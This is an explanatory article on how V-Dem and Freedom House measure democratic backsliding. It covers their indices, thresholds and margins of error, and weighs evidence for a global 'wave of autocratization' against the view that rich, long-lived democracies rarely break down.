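# How often democracies decline: evidence from V-Dem and Freedom House

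## How V-Dem and Freedom House measure democracy

Democratic backsliding is a decline in the quality of democracy in a country that starts as a democracy, whether or not it remains one. Most research on how often this happens uses two sets of yearly ratings. One comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, which scores countries on hundreds of features of political life, with some scores going back to 1789. The other comes from Freedom House, a research and advocacy group in Washington, whose *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) rates political rights and civil liberties in 195 countries and 13 territories.

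*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual summary (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), listed 44 countries as moving away from democracy in 2025, while Freedom House recorded declines in 54. The two groups use different rules, so it is hard to tell whether their figures agree without knowing what each counts as a decline.

### Decline, breakdown and the coup

V-Dem uses "autocratization" for any substantial move away from democracy, whether it begins in a democracy or in an autocracy. A dictatorship that closes its last independent newspaper is autocratizing but not backsliding, because it was not a democracy to begin with. Democratic breakdown is the point at which a country stops counting as a democracy under a stated rule. Researchers who use different rules can date the same breakdown to different years, or disagree about whether one took place.

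The most familiar kind of breakdown is the coup, in which soldiers or other armed men seize power. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued that classic coups had become rarer since the Cold War and that slower methods had become more common. The main one was executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader gradually weakens the checks on executive power, usually through legal means such as new laws, court appointments or constitutional amendments.

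An example of each occurred in 2025. In Guinea-Bissau, armed men stormed the election commission's office after the November elections and destroyed ballots. The country lost 8 points on Freedom House's 100-point scale, the largest fall of the year. In El Salvador, a legislature controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five years to six. The country lost 5 points, partly for these changes and partly for pressure on academics and journalists.

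Unlike a coup, executive aggrandizement often has no specific date, because each step may be lawful and may look minor on its own. This is the main reason researchers want graded scores as well as a yes-or-no label. If aggrandizement goes far enough, it may produce competitive authoritarianism, a regime in which elections are real but the incumbent abuses state power to disadvantage opponents.

A base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable cases over a stated period, and the reference class is the group of past cases chosen as comparable. The hazard is the chance that a country that is a democracy at the start of a year stops being one during that year. If 100 countries begin a year as democracies and two of those democracies break down before it ends, the hazard for that year is 2 percent. At a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, about 40 in 100 democracies would break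 down within 25 years. Whether that figure would apply to Sweden, for example, depends on the reference class, and much of the argument about democratic decline concerns established democracies. These are countries rated democratic without a break for a long time, though studies differ on how long that must be.

### V-Dem's experts and their questions

V-Dem has research assistants collect facts that are easy to look up, such as whether a political system has an upper chamber, while country experts rate features that require judgment, such as how far judges can rule against the government (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*).

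More than 5,000 experts have answered V-Dem's surveys since the project began collecting data in 2012. About 85 percent are academics, and most of the others work in media or public affairs. V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for every question in every country and year, and at least three of the five should be citizens or permanent residents of the country. It turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials. Experts answer only the surveys that match their field, such as the judiciary, the media or elections, and they don't see one another's answers. They receive a small fee. V-Dem keeps their names secret for their safety and because some governments would have reason to pressure them.

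Most questions have a short, ordered set of answers. For example, one asks whether an election was free of violence by people outside the government and the ruling party. An expert gives a 0 for widespread violence with many deaths or refugees, a 1 for significant violence in limited parts of the country, a 2 for a day or two of limited outbursts, a 3 for a few isolated acts in which nobody died, and a 4 for a peaceful vote. The expert also rates his or her confidence in the answer on a scale up to 100.

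Written descriptions help, but experts still don't all use the scale in the same way. As Coppedge and colleagues point out, one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "not really". If a strict group of experts rated one country and a lenient group rated an equally democratic neighbor, a plain average of each group's ratings would make the neighbor look more democratic.

V-Dem adjusts for differences in how experts rate countries by using item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing. The technique is used in exams to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions, and V-Dem uses it to separate a country's condition from the rater's habits. V-Dem assumes that election violence, for example, varies along a continuous scale that no one observes directly, and it treats each expert's answer as an imperfect measurement on that scale. The model uses the pattern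 of agreement and disagreement among experts to estimate how reliable each one is and where each draws the line between adjacent scores, such as a 1 and a 2. Experts who diverge erratically from their colleagues get less weight.

This method would not work if every expert rated only one country, because a low rating could reflect either a harsh rater or a bad situation. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate additional countries. About 600 have done so over long periods, covering 2.5 countries each on average. V-Dem also gives experts anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries that can be rated without local knowledge. If most experts give a vignette a 2 and one gives it a 1, the lower rating suggests that this expert is stricter, and the model can adjust for that in the expert's ratings of real countries. Coppedge and colleagues concede that even extensive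 cross-rating does not fully solve the problem of comparing countries, and they add further statistical adjustments.

The model's output for each question is a best estimate with a margin of error. The standard margin covers the range that holds 68 percent of the probability, roughly one standard deviation on either side, and it widens where experts disagree or where few of them have rated the case. V-Dem treats a difference between two scores as real when their margins do not overlap. With 68 percent margins that is a fairly loose test. For two equally uncertain and unrelated estimates, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in six. (Ratings of one country in neighboring years come mostly from the same people, so their errors are related and the figure is only a guide.)

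V-Dem has also checked whether experts' personal traits predict their scores. Only country of origin did so consistently. Experts scored their own countries more harshly, and the model accounts for this. A shift toward pessimism among all experts would be harder to correct, because the model works largely by comparing experts with one another. Scholars dispute whether such a shift has occurred.

### The Electoral and Liberal Democracy Indices

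V-Dem combines its estimates in stages. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) runs from 0 to 1 and follows political scientist Robert Dahl's idea of "polyarchy", the set of institutions that make rulers answer to citizens through elections. Its five parts, each also scored from 0 to 1, are elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association, and freedom of expression (including the media).

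V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) is the midpoint between a weighted average of its five parts and their product. Averaging lets strength in one part make up for weakness in another, whereas a single score near zero drags the whole product down. That seems right for a country where everyone may vote but the count is fraudulent. V-Dem uses the midpoint because it found no strong reason to prefer either method. The average gives clean elections, association and expression a weight of a quarter each, and the two more formal parts, elected officials and suffrage, an eighth each.

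V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) is halfway between the weighted average of five component scores and their product. A hypothetical country that scores 1.00 each for elected officials and suffrage, 0.90 each for clean elections and freedom of association, and 0.85 for freedom of expression has a weighted average of 0.91 and a product of 0.69. Its EDI is therefore 0.80.

Coppedge and colleagues report that scores from other reasonable formulas correlate with the official scores at 0.94 or higher, so countries keep nearly the same rank whichever formula is used. The general level of the scores does change, with formulas that rely on multiplication pushing them toward zero. This matters little for rankings but more for any rule that uses a fixed cutoff, as V-Dem's own classification of regimes does.

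The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) adds what elections alone leave out. Its second ingredient, the liberal component, is the average of three scores: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. The V-Dem codebook gives the formula as:

LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × liberal component + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × liberal component

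The last term has half the weight and multiplies the two components, so strong courts add more to the score in a country with good elections than in one without. V-Dem chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component would also have an LDI of 0.5.

If the invented country has a liberal component of 0.90, the calculation runs as follows. An EDI of 0.80 raised to the power 1.585 is 0.702. A quarter of that is 0.176, a quarter of 0.90 is 0.225, and half of 0.702 times 0.90 is 0.316. The sum is 0.72. Now let the country decline in two different ways:

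| Situation | EDI | Liberal component | LDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Courts and legislature lose power, elections and media unharmed | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Elections and media suffer, courts and legislature unharmed | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Both declines lower the country's LDI by 0.18, to the same level, but voters would experience them very differently. The opposition can still win the next election on fair terms after the first decline, but may not be able to after the second. Because the LDI alone doesn't show which component fell, it helps to check the EDI and the liberal component separately before drawing conclusions.

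### Regime types and the grey zone

Counting democracies requires categories as well as scores on a continuous scale. V-Dem uses Regimes of the World (RoW), which sorts countries into four types. Anna Lührmann, Marcus Tannenberg and Staffan Lindberg built the scheme on V-Dem data.

| Type | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature |
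| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections exist on paper, but the country misses at least one condition for electoral democracy |
| Electoral democracy | EDI above 0.5, and scores above 2 on the 0 to 4 questions about whether elections are truly multiparty and whether they are free and fair |
| Liberal democracy | The same conditions, plus a liberal component above 0.8 and high scores for access to justice and for transparent, predictable enforcement of the law |

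Under RoW, a democracy breaks down when it moves from either democratic type to either autocratic type. A move from liberal to electoral democracy is a loss of quality, possibly a serious one, but the country remains a democracy. Our World in Data also publishes a version of RoW. *The 'Regimes of the World' data*, the site's guide, explains that this version covers more countries and years and refines some of the coding rules, so its counts may differ from V-Dem's.

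Countries close to a cutoff are hard to classify with certainty. A country with an EDI of 0.52 counts as a democracy if it meets the other conditions, but if its margin of error runs from 0.48 to 0.56, the experts' answers are also consistent with its being an autocracy. V-Dem places a country in the "grey zone" when its margin of error overlaps the cutoff between two types.

Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, but allowing for the margins of error, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The grey zone includes 13 countries classed as democracies that might be autocracies, and 8 classed as autocracies that might be democracies. A reported loss of two or three democracies since the previous year is well within the margins of error.

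### When a decline counts as an episode

Scores fluctuate from year to year, so a useful count of declining countries has to exclude small changes. V-Dem's Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) rules do this with the EDI. A possible episode of autocratization begins when the score falls by more than 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the falls add up to more than 0.1. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in a single year or by 0.1 over several, or when five years pass without another qualifying fall. The same rules, with rises and falls swapped, identify episodes of democratization.

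Another invented country shows how this works in practice:

| Year | EDI | Change | Total fall since the episode opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | | |
| 2 | 0.715 | −0.005 | Too small to open an episode |
| 3 | 0.690 | −0.025 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.660 | −0.030 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.660 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 0.630 | −0.030 | 0.085 |
| 7 | 0.600 | −0.030 | 0.115 |

The decline in the table starts in year 3. The pause in year 5 does not end it, because the rules allow a few years without further decline. The total drop passes 0.1 only in year 7, so the country is not classified as an autocratizer until then, although its decline is then dated from year 3. Recent years therefore look somewhat better at first than they do later, because some declines already under way have not yet reached the threshold. The country's EDI stays well above 0.5 throughout, so this case counts as backsliding but not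 as democratic breakdown.

If the score had risen by 0.04 in year 5, the episode would have ended with a total decline of 0.055 and would not have been counted. In a U-turn, by contrast, an episode that has already qualified as autocratization stops and is followed by renewed democratization.

These rules miss two kinds of decline. The first is slow decline. A country that lost 0.009 a year for twelve years would fall by 0.108 without ever starting an episode. Because the rules use the EDI, they also miss even a steep decline that is confined to courts and legislatures. The invented country whose LDI fell from 0.72 to 0.54 while its EDI stayed at 0.80 would not be counted among the autocratizers. The two indices tend to move together, since leaders who weaken courts often target the press as well, but they can move at different rates.

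### Election years and revised histories

Most of the questions behind the EDI's clean elections score, such as those on vote buying, voter registers and intimidation, make sense only when there has been an election. According to its codebook, V-Dem carries the score from the last election forward until the country votes again, as long as the country's system of elections remains in place. It does the same with the question on whether elections are multiparty, which feeds into the freedom of association score.

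If a government wins a clean election and then spends three years filling the electoral commission with loyalists and striking opponents off the voter rolls, its clean elections score stays the same until the year of the next vote, when all the damage to elections enters the index at once. The EDI may still fall before then, because experts rate censorship and the repression of civic groups every year, and the liberal component may fall too. Stable clean elections scores between votes are therefore weak evidence that elections are safe, and a sudden drop in an election year may reflect damage done long before.

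The second peculiarity is that scores for past years change. Every March V-Dem releases a new version of its dataset and, as Nord and colleagues note, recalculates the scores for every year, correcting those in earlier reports. According to V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions*, scores change because experts may revise their old ratings when they learn more, some experts leave and others join, and new countries enter the data. Since the model estimates each expert's rating habits by comparison with all the others, a change in one part of the data can alter scores elsewhere.

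For this reason V-Dem warns against comparing index values from different releases. A country's score for a given year may be just above the line for electoral democracy in one release and just below it in the next. Comparing the number of democracies in a 2021 report with the number in the 2026 report therefore mixes real change with revision. A proper comparison takes both years from the 2026 data. A borderline country's published label is also provisional, especially for recent years, which have had the least time to be revised.

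### How Freedom House scores countries

Freedom House uses a simpler method than V-Dem. It asks 25 questions about each country and scores each answer from 0 to 4. Ten questions concern political rights, for a maximum of 40 points, and fifteen concern civil liberties, for a maximum of 60. Newspapers usually quote the total out of 100.

The political rights questions cover elections, political competition and the working of government. They include whether the head of government came to power through free and fair elections, whether the opposition has a realistic chance of winning, and whether elected representatives really decide policy. The civil liberties questions cover expression and belief, association, the rule of law, and personal autonomy. Freedom House says it rates the freedom people have in practice rather than the conduct of governments as such, so insurgents and armed gangs can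 also lower a country's score.

Freedom House's staff and outside analysts draft a report on each country and propose points for each question. Staff and expert advisers then review the proposals in meetings. Consistency depends on these discussions, because Freedom House doesn't use a statistical model to adjust for strict and lenient analysts. It also publishes no margin of error.

Freedom House publishes the reasons for its scores. Its 2026 report on the United States, for example, follows each question with several paragraphs on the events that shaped the score, so a reader who thinks a score is unfair can see the basis for it. Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, points out that V-Dem's experts assign their scores without recording the factual basis for them, and has proposed using language models to assemble referenced background information that experts could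 check.

Freedom House also classifies each country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. It divides the political rights and civil liberties scores into seven bands each and bases the status on the two bands, which count equally even though political rights are worth up to 40 points and civil liberties up to 60. In the 2026 edition, the United States had 32 points for political rights and 49 for civil liberties. Both scores are in the second-highest band (30 to 35 and 44 to 52), so it counts as Free. A country in the third-highest band on both (24 to 29 and 35 to 43) is Partly Free.

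Because the bands are wide, a country's score can change considerably without changing its status. A country with 32 points for political rights and 49 for civil liberties could lose seven points without leaving either band. Hungary's score fell from 93 in 2005 to 65 in 2025, but its status changed only once, from Free to Partly Free in 2018. Two countries with the same total can also differ in status. With a total of 72, a country is Partly Free if it has 29 points for political rights and 43 for civil liberties, but Free if it has 36 for each.

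### What each source can and cannot detect

V-Dem is better for measuring gradual change in a particular institution. It scores courts, legislatures, media and elections separately, and its margins of error give some idea of whether a small change is meaningful. Freedom House scores each question in whole points, so a decline in press freedom too slight to lower the score by a point doesn't show up. Its scale also can't show much further decline in countries already near the bottom. Sudan scored 1 out of 100 after the mass killings of 2025, so further atrocities could hardly lower its score.

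The two organizations also count declining countries differently. Freedom House counts 54 countries that lost at least one point in 2025 for any reason, including war. V-Dem counts 44 countries that are still in larger and usually longer declines, some of which may have started years earlier. A country could easily be in one group and not the other even if both organizations agreed on the facts.

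Compressing many features into one number also loses information. In *The principal components of electoral regimes*, Wiesner, Bien and Wilson (2024) analyzed the V-Dem questions behind the EDI for more than 12,000 country-years between 1900 and 2021 to find the main dimensions along which countries differ. The first dimension had a correlation of 0.94 with the EDI, which is good evidence that the index measures something these features have in common. But they also found a second dimension that the EDI misses, running from countries with orderly elections and few liberties to countries with more liberties and disorderly elections. At an EDI of around 0.25, for example, tightly run one-party states such as Cuba and Vietnam score about the same as Zimbabwe and Cambodia, despite differing on this second dimension. The problem is worst below 0.5, where autocracies are, and fades among high-scoring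 democracies, which resemble one another more. Even among democracies, though, the EDI can miss changes, as in the United Kingdom, where it barely moved between 2011 and 2021 although Wiesner and colleagues found that civil liberties had weakened.

Coppedge and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between V-Dem's EDI and Freedom House's political rights scores. Most of that agreement comes from the vast differences between countries like Norway and North Korea, which any sensible method would detect. Two sources can rank the world's countries almost identically and still differ on whether a given democracy slipped by a few points last year. Changes of that size matter most for judging the health of old and rich democracies.

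## The view that democracy is in a long worldwide decline

For more than a decade, the main organizations that rate democracy have found more countries losing democratic quality than gaining it. Because they agree on this general direction, disputes over a few points in one country's score matter less for the world as a whole. Staffan Lindberg, the political scientist who directed the V-Dem Institute until 2025, calls the decline a "third wave of autocratization". The name comes from Samuel Huntington's description of democracy spreading in waves, the third of which began with Portugal's revolution in 1974.

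Lührmann and Lindberg (2019), in *A New Way of Measuring Shifts Toward Autocracy*, dated the start of the wave of democratic decline to 1994 and counted 75 substantial episodes since then. On this view, the decline began while many other countries were still becoming more democratic, and few people noticed it for years.

### Twenty years of counts

The plainest evidence for the view is a comparison of 2005 with 2025, both taken from V-Dem's 2026 data:

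| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries autocratizing | 12 | 44 |
| Countries democratizing | 27 | 18 |
| Share of people in autocratizing countries | 9% | 41% |
| Share of people in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share of people in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |

The number of autocratizing countries passed the number of democratizing ones in 2012 and reached a record 50 in 2021. Nord and colleagues count 73 democratizing countries at the peak in 1992, but about 18 to 20 in most years since 2012.

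Much of the loss has been in the quality of democracies rather than their number. Liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, while electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56, partly because some liberal democracies became electoral ones. The total number of democracies fell only from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025. Autocracies have also become more severe, with the number of closed autocracies rising from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

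Freedom House uses different raters and different rules, and its scores show twenty straight years in which more countries declined than improved. In 2005, the last year before the run began, gains were well ahead:

| Year | Countries that improved | Countries that declined |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 83 | 53 |
| 2010 | 34 | 49 |
| 2015 | 43 | 72 |
| 2020 | 28 | 73 |
| 2022 | 34 | 35 |
| 2025 | 35 | 54 |

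Since a one-point change is enough to be counted, these counts show how widespread the changes were but not how large they were. Freedom House's status labels give a better idea of where the large changes happened. Of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free ever since. Partly Free countries did much worse. Nineteen fell to Not Free, while nine rose to Free and are still there.

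A third set of ratings comes from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization in Stockholm that supports democracy. According to its press release, *Global Democracy Report* (2026), 2025 was the eleventh year in a row in which more countries fell than rose in overall performance, the longest such run in records that begin in 1975. About 57 percent of countries declined on at least one key indicator between 2020 and 2025. Judicial independence was at its lowest in 36 years and the credibility of elections at its lowest in 30.

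In International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026), the organization's head, Kevin Casas-Zamora, says that 81 percent of indicators across all countries did not change, and describes the result as "a story of stagnation, not transformation". Both figures can be true because each country has many indicators. A country with one falling score and two dozen steady ones is among the 57 percent of countries with a decline, but nearly all of its scores are among the 81 percent of indicators that did not change.

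Casas-Zamora was also cautious about Europe, where International IDEA found 77 declines and 42 improvements over the same five years. He said the findings did not suggest that European democracy as a whole was in danger, though its weaknesses were multiplying (Euractiv, *La démocratie est en déclin dans plus de la moitié de l'Europe*, 2026).

The agreement among the three organizations is good evidence about the direction of the trend, but it is weaker than three independent findings would be. International IDEA takes part of its data from V-Dem's expert surveys, and all the raters read much of the same news.

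### Counting countries or counting people

How far democracy has fallen depends heavily on whether each country or each person counts equally. Nord and colleagues average the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) across the world in four ways:

| What the average gives weight to | Peak | Fall from peak to 2025 | Last time the level was this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
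| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| Territory | not stated | not stated | 1989 |
| Size of the economy | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | no time in the past 50 years |

All four averages have fallen. Even the smallest decline, in the average country, has been statistically significant since 2020. But V-Dem's headline claim that the gains of the third wave of democratization are "almost eradicated" uses the population-weighted average. The average country has fallen only to its 1995 level, and most of those gains came before then. There are 87 democracies now, compared with 36 in 1975.

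V-Dem defends its preference for the population average. Nord and colleagues argue that democracy means rule by the people, so the amount of democracy in the world depends on how many people enjoy it. An average of countries gives the Seychelles the same weight as India, and they do not accept that progress in a small country makes up for losses in a huge one. This is reasonable if the concern is how many people can speak freely or vote out a government.

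The main objection is that a population average can turn on one or two countries. India has almost 1.5 billion people, about 18 percent of the world's population, and its LDI has fallen by 0.309 since 2008. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 0.056 in the world average. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, and its score has fallen by 0.218 since 2023, which takes off another 0.009. The whole decline since 2003 is about 0.117, so India accounts for nearly half of it and the United States for about 8 percent. If both had kept their earlier scores, the population average would have fallen by about 13 percent instead of 30, close to the 10 percent fall in the average country. (This is a rough calculation, because it uses today's populations throughout and the two declines started after 2003.)

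India matters even more to the share of people living in autocracies. That share has risen 24 points since 2005, from 50 to 74 percent, and India has about 18 percent of the world's people. V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2017. Indonesia and Mexico, also populous, moved from democracy to autocracy in V-Dem's classification in 2024, but both are still in the grey zone between the two.

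The fall in the share of people living in liberal democracies has a similar explanation. The share was just under 12 percent in V-Dem's previous report, according to a summary by Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for democracy. It is now 7 percent, mostly because V-Dem moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025.

Weighted averages can also change without any country's institutions changing. If the population grows faster in autocracies than in democracies, the population-weighted average level of democracy falls. The average weighted by economic size likewise falls if autocracies' economies grow faster. China's economy has grown much faster than Europe's since 2000, and that alone would have lowered this average.

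The population average is the better guide to how people live, but each country should count once when estimating the chance that a particular democracy will decline, because India's decline is one case regardless of its population. The population average's return to its 1978 level is therefore little help in judging how safe democracy is in Portugal or Japan.

The trend also varies by region. Scott Mainwaring, a political scientist who studies Latin America, describes a burst of democratization there between 1978 and 2002, followed by two decades of "modest erosion". In *The Third Wave's Lessons for Democracy* (2025), he argues that democracies often stagnate, neither becoming more democratic nor breaking down. The decline has been much larger in South and Central Asia. V-Dem puts the level of democracy for the average person there back where it was in 1976, when India was under emergency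 rule and the government had jailed much of the opposition.

### Elected leaders and coups

Those who believe in a global wave also argue that democracies now decline differently. Nord and colleagues call executive aggrandizement by elected leaders the typical process of the past 25 years. They describe twenty current declines in detail, the ten largest that followed a period of stability and the ten largest that followed a recent democratic opening. Sorting these by their main cause gives a rough idea of how common aggrandizement is:

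| Main cause of the decline | Cases | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Elected governments | 14 | Argentina, Armenia, El Salvador, Georgia, Greece, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nicaragua, Romania, Serbia, Slovakia, United States |
| Military coup | 3 | Burkina Faso, Myanmar, Niger |
| Civil war | 1 | Libya |
| Legislature | 1 | Peru |
| Hereditary ruler | 1 | Kuwait |

Elected governments presided over 14 of the 20 declines. A few of these cases are arguable. In Romania, for example, the decline involved foreign interference and a court's decision to annul an election, as well as pressure from the government. Even so, coups come a distant second. None of the ten declines that followed a period of stability was a coup.

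Elected leaders have usually taken about a decade to do serious damage, whereas a coup can do it in a day. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year fall in the LDI than the United States had in 2025. Five of these falls came from military coups, and the sixth was in Tunisia, where the elected president seized extra powers. El Salvador is one of the few countries where an elected leader has done such damage almost as fast as a coup. Its score fell sharply between 2019 and 2021, when President Bukele's allies in the legislature replaced senior judges.

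Coups still happen, however. Freedom House counts nine African countries that have had one since 2019, including Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in 2025. It lists four main causes of the largest declines since 2005: armed conflict, coups, attacks on institutions by elected leaders, and crackdowns by rulers who were already authoritarian. Armed conflict and authoritarian crackdowns mostly affect countries that were not healthy democracies to begin with. Attacks on institutions by elected leaders are therefore the main danger for a stable democracy, but they explain a smaller part of the worldwide fall in freedom.

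### Which institutions suffer first

Freedom of expression has worsened in more countries than anything else V-Dem measures. Nord and colleagues compare each country's scores with those of ten years earlier and count a change only if it is at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the margins of error do not overlap. In 2000, freedom of expression had improved in 52 countries over the previous decade and worsened in 5. In 2025, it had improved in 11 and worsened in 44. Freedom of association had improved in 54 countries and worsened in 2 in 2000, and had improved in 5 and worsened in 24 in 2025.

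The pattern is similar within the 44 autocratizing countries. The following table shows how many of them have become substantially worse on some of V-Dem's questions since their declines began:

| What has become worse | Countries out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Government censorship of the media | 32 |
| Repression of civil society groups | 30 |
| Academic and cultural expression | 28 |
| Self-censorship by the media | 26 |
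| Independence of the election authority | 25 |
| Intimidation by the government at elections | 21 |
| Freedom and fairness of elections overall | 20 |
| Investigation of the executive by the legislature | 20 |

V-Dem now records repression of civil society in 68 percent of autocratizing countries, up from 49 percent (22 of 45) a year earlier.

Nord and colleagues call freedom of expression "often the first 'domino' to fall". This makes sense, because a government that controls the news can attack the courts later with less resistance, and pressure on an editor or a broadcaster's owner attracts less attention than canceling an election. But the table shows how many countries have been affected, not the order in which their institutions declined. A country that weakened its courts years before it censored its newspapers would still appear in the censorship row.

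Two features of V-Dem's method also make it more likely to pick up declines in freedom of expression than declines in other areas. Censorship scores can change every year, while most election scores stay fixed between elections, and the rules for identifying autocratizing countries leave out courts and legislatures.

Other evidence supports the claim that expression has declined most widely. Freedom House finds that media freedom, personal expression and due process have fallen furthest over twenty years. Seema Shah reports in International IDEA's *Cracks in the bedrock* (2026) that almost a quarter of countries declined on freedom of expression or of the press between 2020 and 2025. The shares were not much lower for elections and for parliament's power to check the executive, at about one in five each.

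Democracy also declines in different ways from country to country. In the United Kingdom, V-Dem attributes most of the decline to reduced freedom of expression and of the media. In Mexico, the ruling party's most striking step was to make judges stand for election, and in Kuwait the emir suspended parliament. Growing censorship is a useful warning sign, but courts can be at risk even where the press is free.

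### The comparison with the 1930s

Lindberg makes the boldest version of the argument in "Fifty Years of the Third Wave(s)", a 2026 article in *Democratization*. According to Nord and colleagues, he finds the current wave of autocratization worse in length, scope and magnitude than the one that brought down much of European democracy before and during the Second World War. He counts 105 episodes of autocratization in 75 countries over the past 25 years.

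The claim about scope is the strongest. Nord and colleagues report that the record holds for the share of countries and the share of the world's people, as well as the number of countries. The shares matter because there are far more countries now than in 1935, which raises a simple count. The share of people again depends a good deal on India, which accounts for 18 of the 41 percent who live in autocratizing countries.

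A larger problem is that V-Dem's tally counts how many countries are getting worse, with no extra weight for those where democracy collapses. Any decline that passes its threshold is one episode, so the United Kingdom today counts the same as Germany would have in 1933. Also, 16 of the 44 countries now on the list were already autocracies when their declines began.

The present wave has also lasted longer, at least 25 years compared with less than 20 for the earlier one, which ran from the mid-1920s to the early 1940s. But its length depends on the starting point. Lührmann and Lindberg start in 1994, when countries moving toward democracy still far outnumbered those moving away. If the wave began only when autocratizing countries became the larger group, it dates from 2012 and is still shorter than the interwar one. Slow declines also lengthen a wave, because a country whose leader takes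 ten years to do what another did in one is counted for ten times as long.

The comparison with the 1930s is weakest on the depth of the decline. Huntington counted 29 democracies at the height of the first wave and only 12 in 1942, a loss of more than half. V-Dem's count has fallen by 8 percent since 2016. The two counts use different definitions, but that is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Lindberg accepts part of this point. According to Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025* (2026), an analysis of the year's democracy reports, he notes that today's declines are much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually don't lead to the same entrenched dictatorship or violence. "Wider and longer than the 1930s" is a fair summary of the evidence, but "worse" is misleading without that qualification.

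Other scholars question whether "wave" is the right word. Tomini (2021) agrees that autocratization deserves study but argues that the idea of a wave explains little and distracts from better questions. The word suggests a common force acting on many countries, but simultaneous declines alone do not show that one exists. The declines involving Hungary's ruling party, Burkina Faso's army and Libya's militias may have little in common except their timing.

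Cassani (2024), in *Reassessing the Wave of Autocratization Hypothesis*, found that the apparent extent of autocratization depends on how it is defined and measured, but that it remains a significant trend under all the definitions and measures he tested. This supports the claim that democracy is declining better than it supports any particular count of declining countries.

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* that early warnings of global decline were overstated. In their view, democracy had stopped expanding, and some disappointed observers mistook that for a retreat. Their account fits the 2000s, when the average country's score was still rising slowly toward its 2012 peak. It fits the years since 2012 less well, assuming the experts who score countries have kept the same standards.

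### Has the wave crested?

The number of autocratizing countries has fallen from 50 in 2021 to 44, and Nord and colleagues acknowledge that the wave may have passed its peak. Re: Russia calculates from Freedom House's figures that an average of 69 countries a year declined between 2015 and 2020, but only 52 a year in the five years since. Part of that drop comes from 2022, when only 35 countries declined, but the average for the other four years, about 57, is still lower than before.

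Nord and colleagues give three reasons for caution. The first is that the total doesn't show how many countries join and leave the list. Ten joined in the 2026 report and eleven left, so the number of countries the wave has ever affected is still growing.

Second, a decline can end because the ruler has consolidated power. Russia and Türkiye are no longer on the list of declining countries because their scores have settled at a low level. Nord and colleagues regard only four of the eleven countries that left the list this time as good news: Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea. In most of the other seven, scores only stopped falling.

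Third, recent counts tend to rise later, because slow declines are added to the totals for earlier years once they pass V-Dem's threshold. The count for 2021 has already risen this way, and the count for 2025 may too. The count fell by only six countries in four years, so later revisions could erase much of the drop.

Nord and colleagues say the worst will be over only when the number of autocratizing countries falls and the number of democratizing countries rises. The number of democratizing countries has not risen; it was 18 in both 2012 and 2025.

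## The view that rich, long-lived democracies almost never fail

A worldwide count of declining countries is a poor guide to the danger facing any one of them. Several political scientists have instead studied which kinds of democracies broke down in the past. Most were poor and less than 20 years old. Daniel Treisman of the University of California, Los Angeles, Adam Przeworski of New York University, and Jason Brownlee, Kenny Miao and Kurt Weyland of the University of Texas at Austin have argued from this evidence that fears for rich, long-lived democracies are overstated. They accept that such democracies can backslide but doubt that they will break down.

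### Income and the habit of losing elections

The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset wrote in 1959 that richer nations had a better chance of staying democratic. In 1997, Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever broken down in a country with an income per head above Argentina's in 1975, the year before a military coup there. They put that income at $6,055 in 1985 prices. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, put it at $16,374 in 2017 prices, leaving out oil income.

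The usual explanation, as Kaufman summarizes it in *Democratic Resilience in the United States* (2025), is that rivals in a rich society do better by competing for a larger share of the wealth under democratic rules than by risking heavy losses to seize all of it. In *Democracy's Surprising Resilience* (2023), even Levitsky and Way, now among the more pessimistic observers of the United States, gave economic development much of the credit for the survival of newer democracies.

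Przeworski makes a similar argument about elections. A government that loses will leave office peacefully if it expects a fair chance of returning, and each past change of government strengthens that expectation. In 2020 he counted 22 such changes in the United States, a world record, and estimated a 1 in 1.8 million chance per election that either side would refuse to respect the result there. The estimate is quoted here from Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post that disputes it.

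That November Donald Trump refused to accept defeat and tried to overturn the result. In the Austin Chronicle's *UT Expert Remains "Bullish" on U.S. Democracy* (2024), Brownlee argues that the country did honor the result, since Joe Biden took office. That is a fair defense of the claim that American democracy would survive, but a weaker one of the 1-in-1.8-million figure, which was meant to cover a refusal by either side, even an unsuccessful one.

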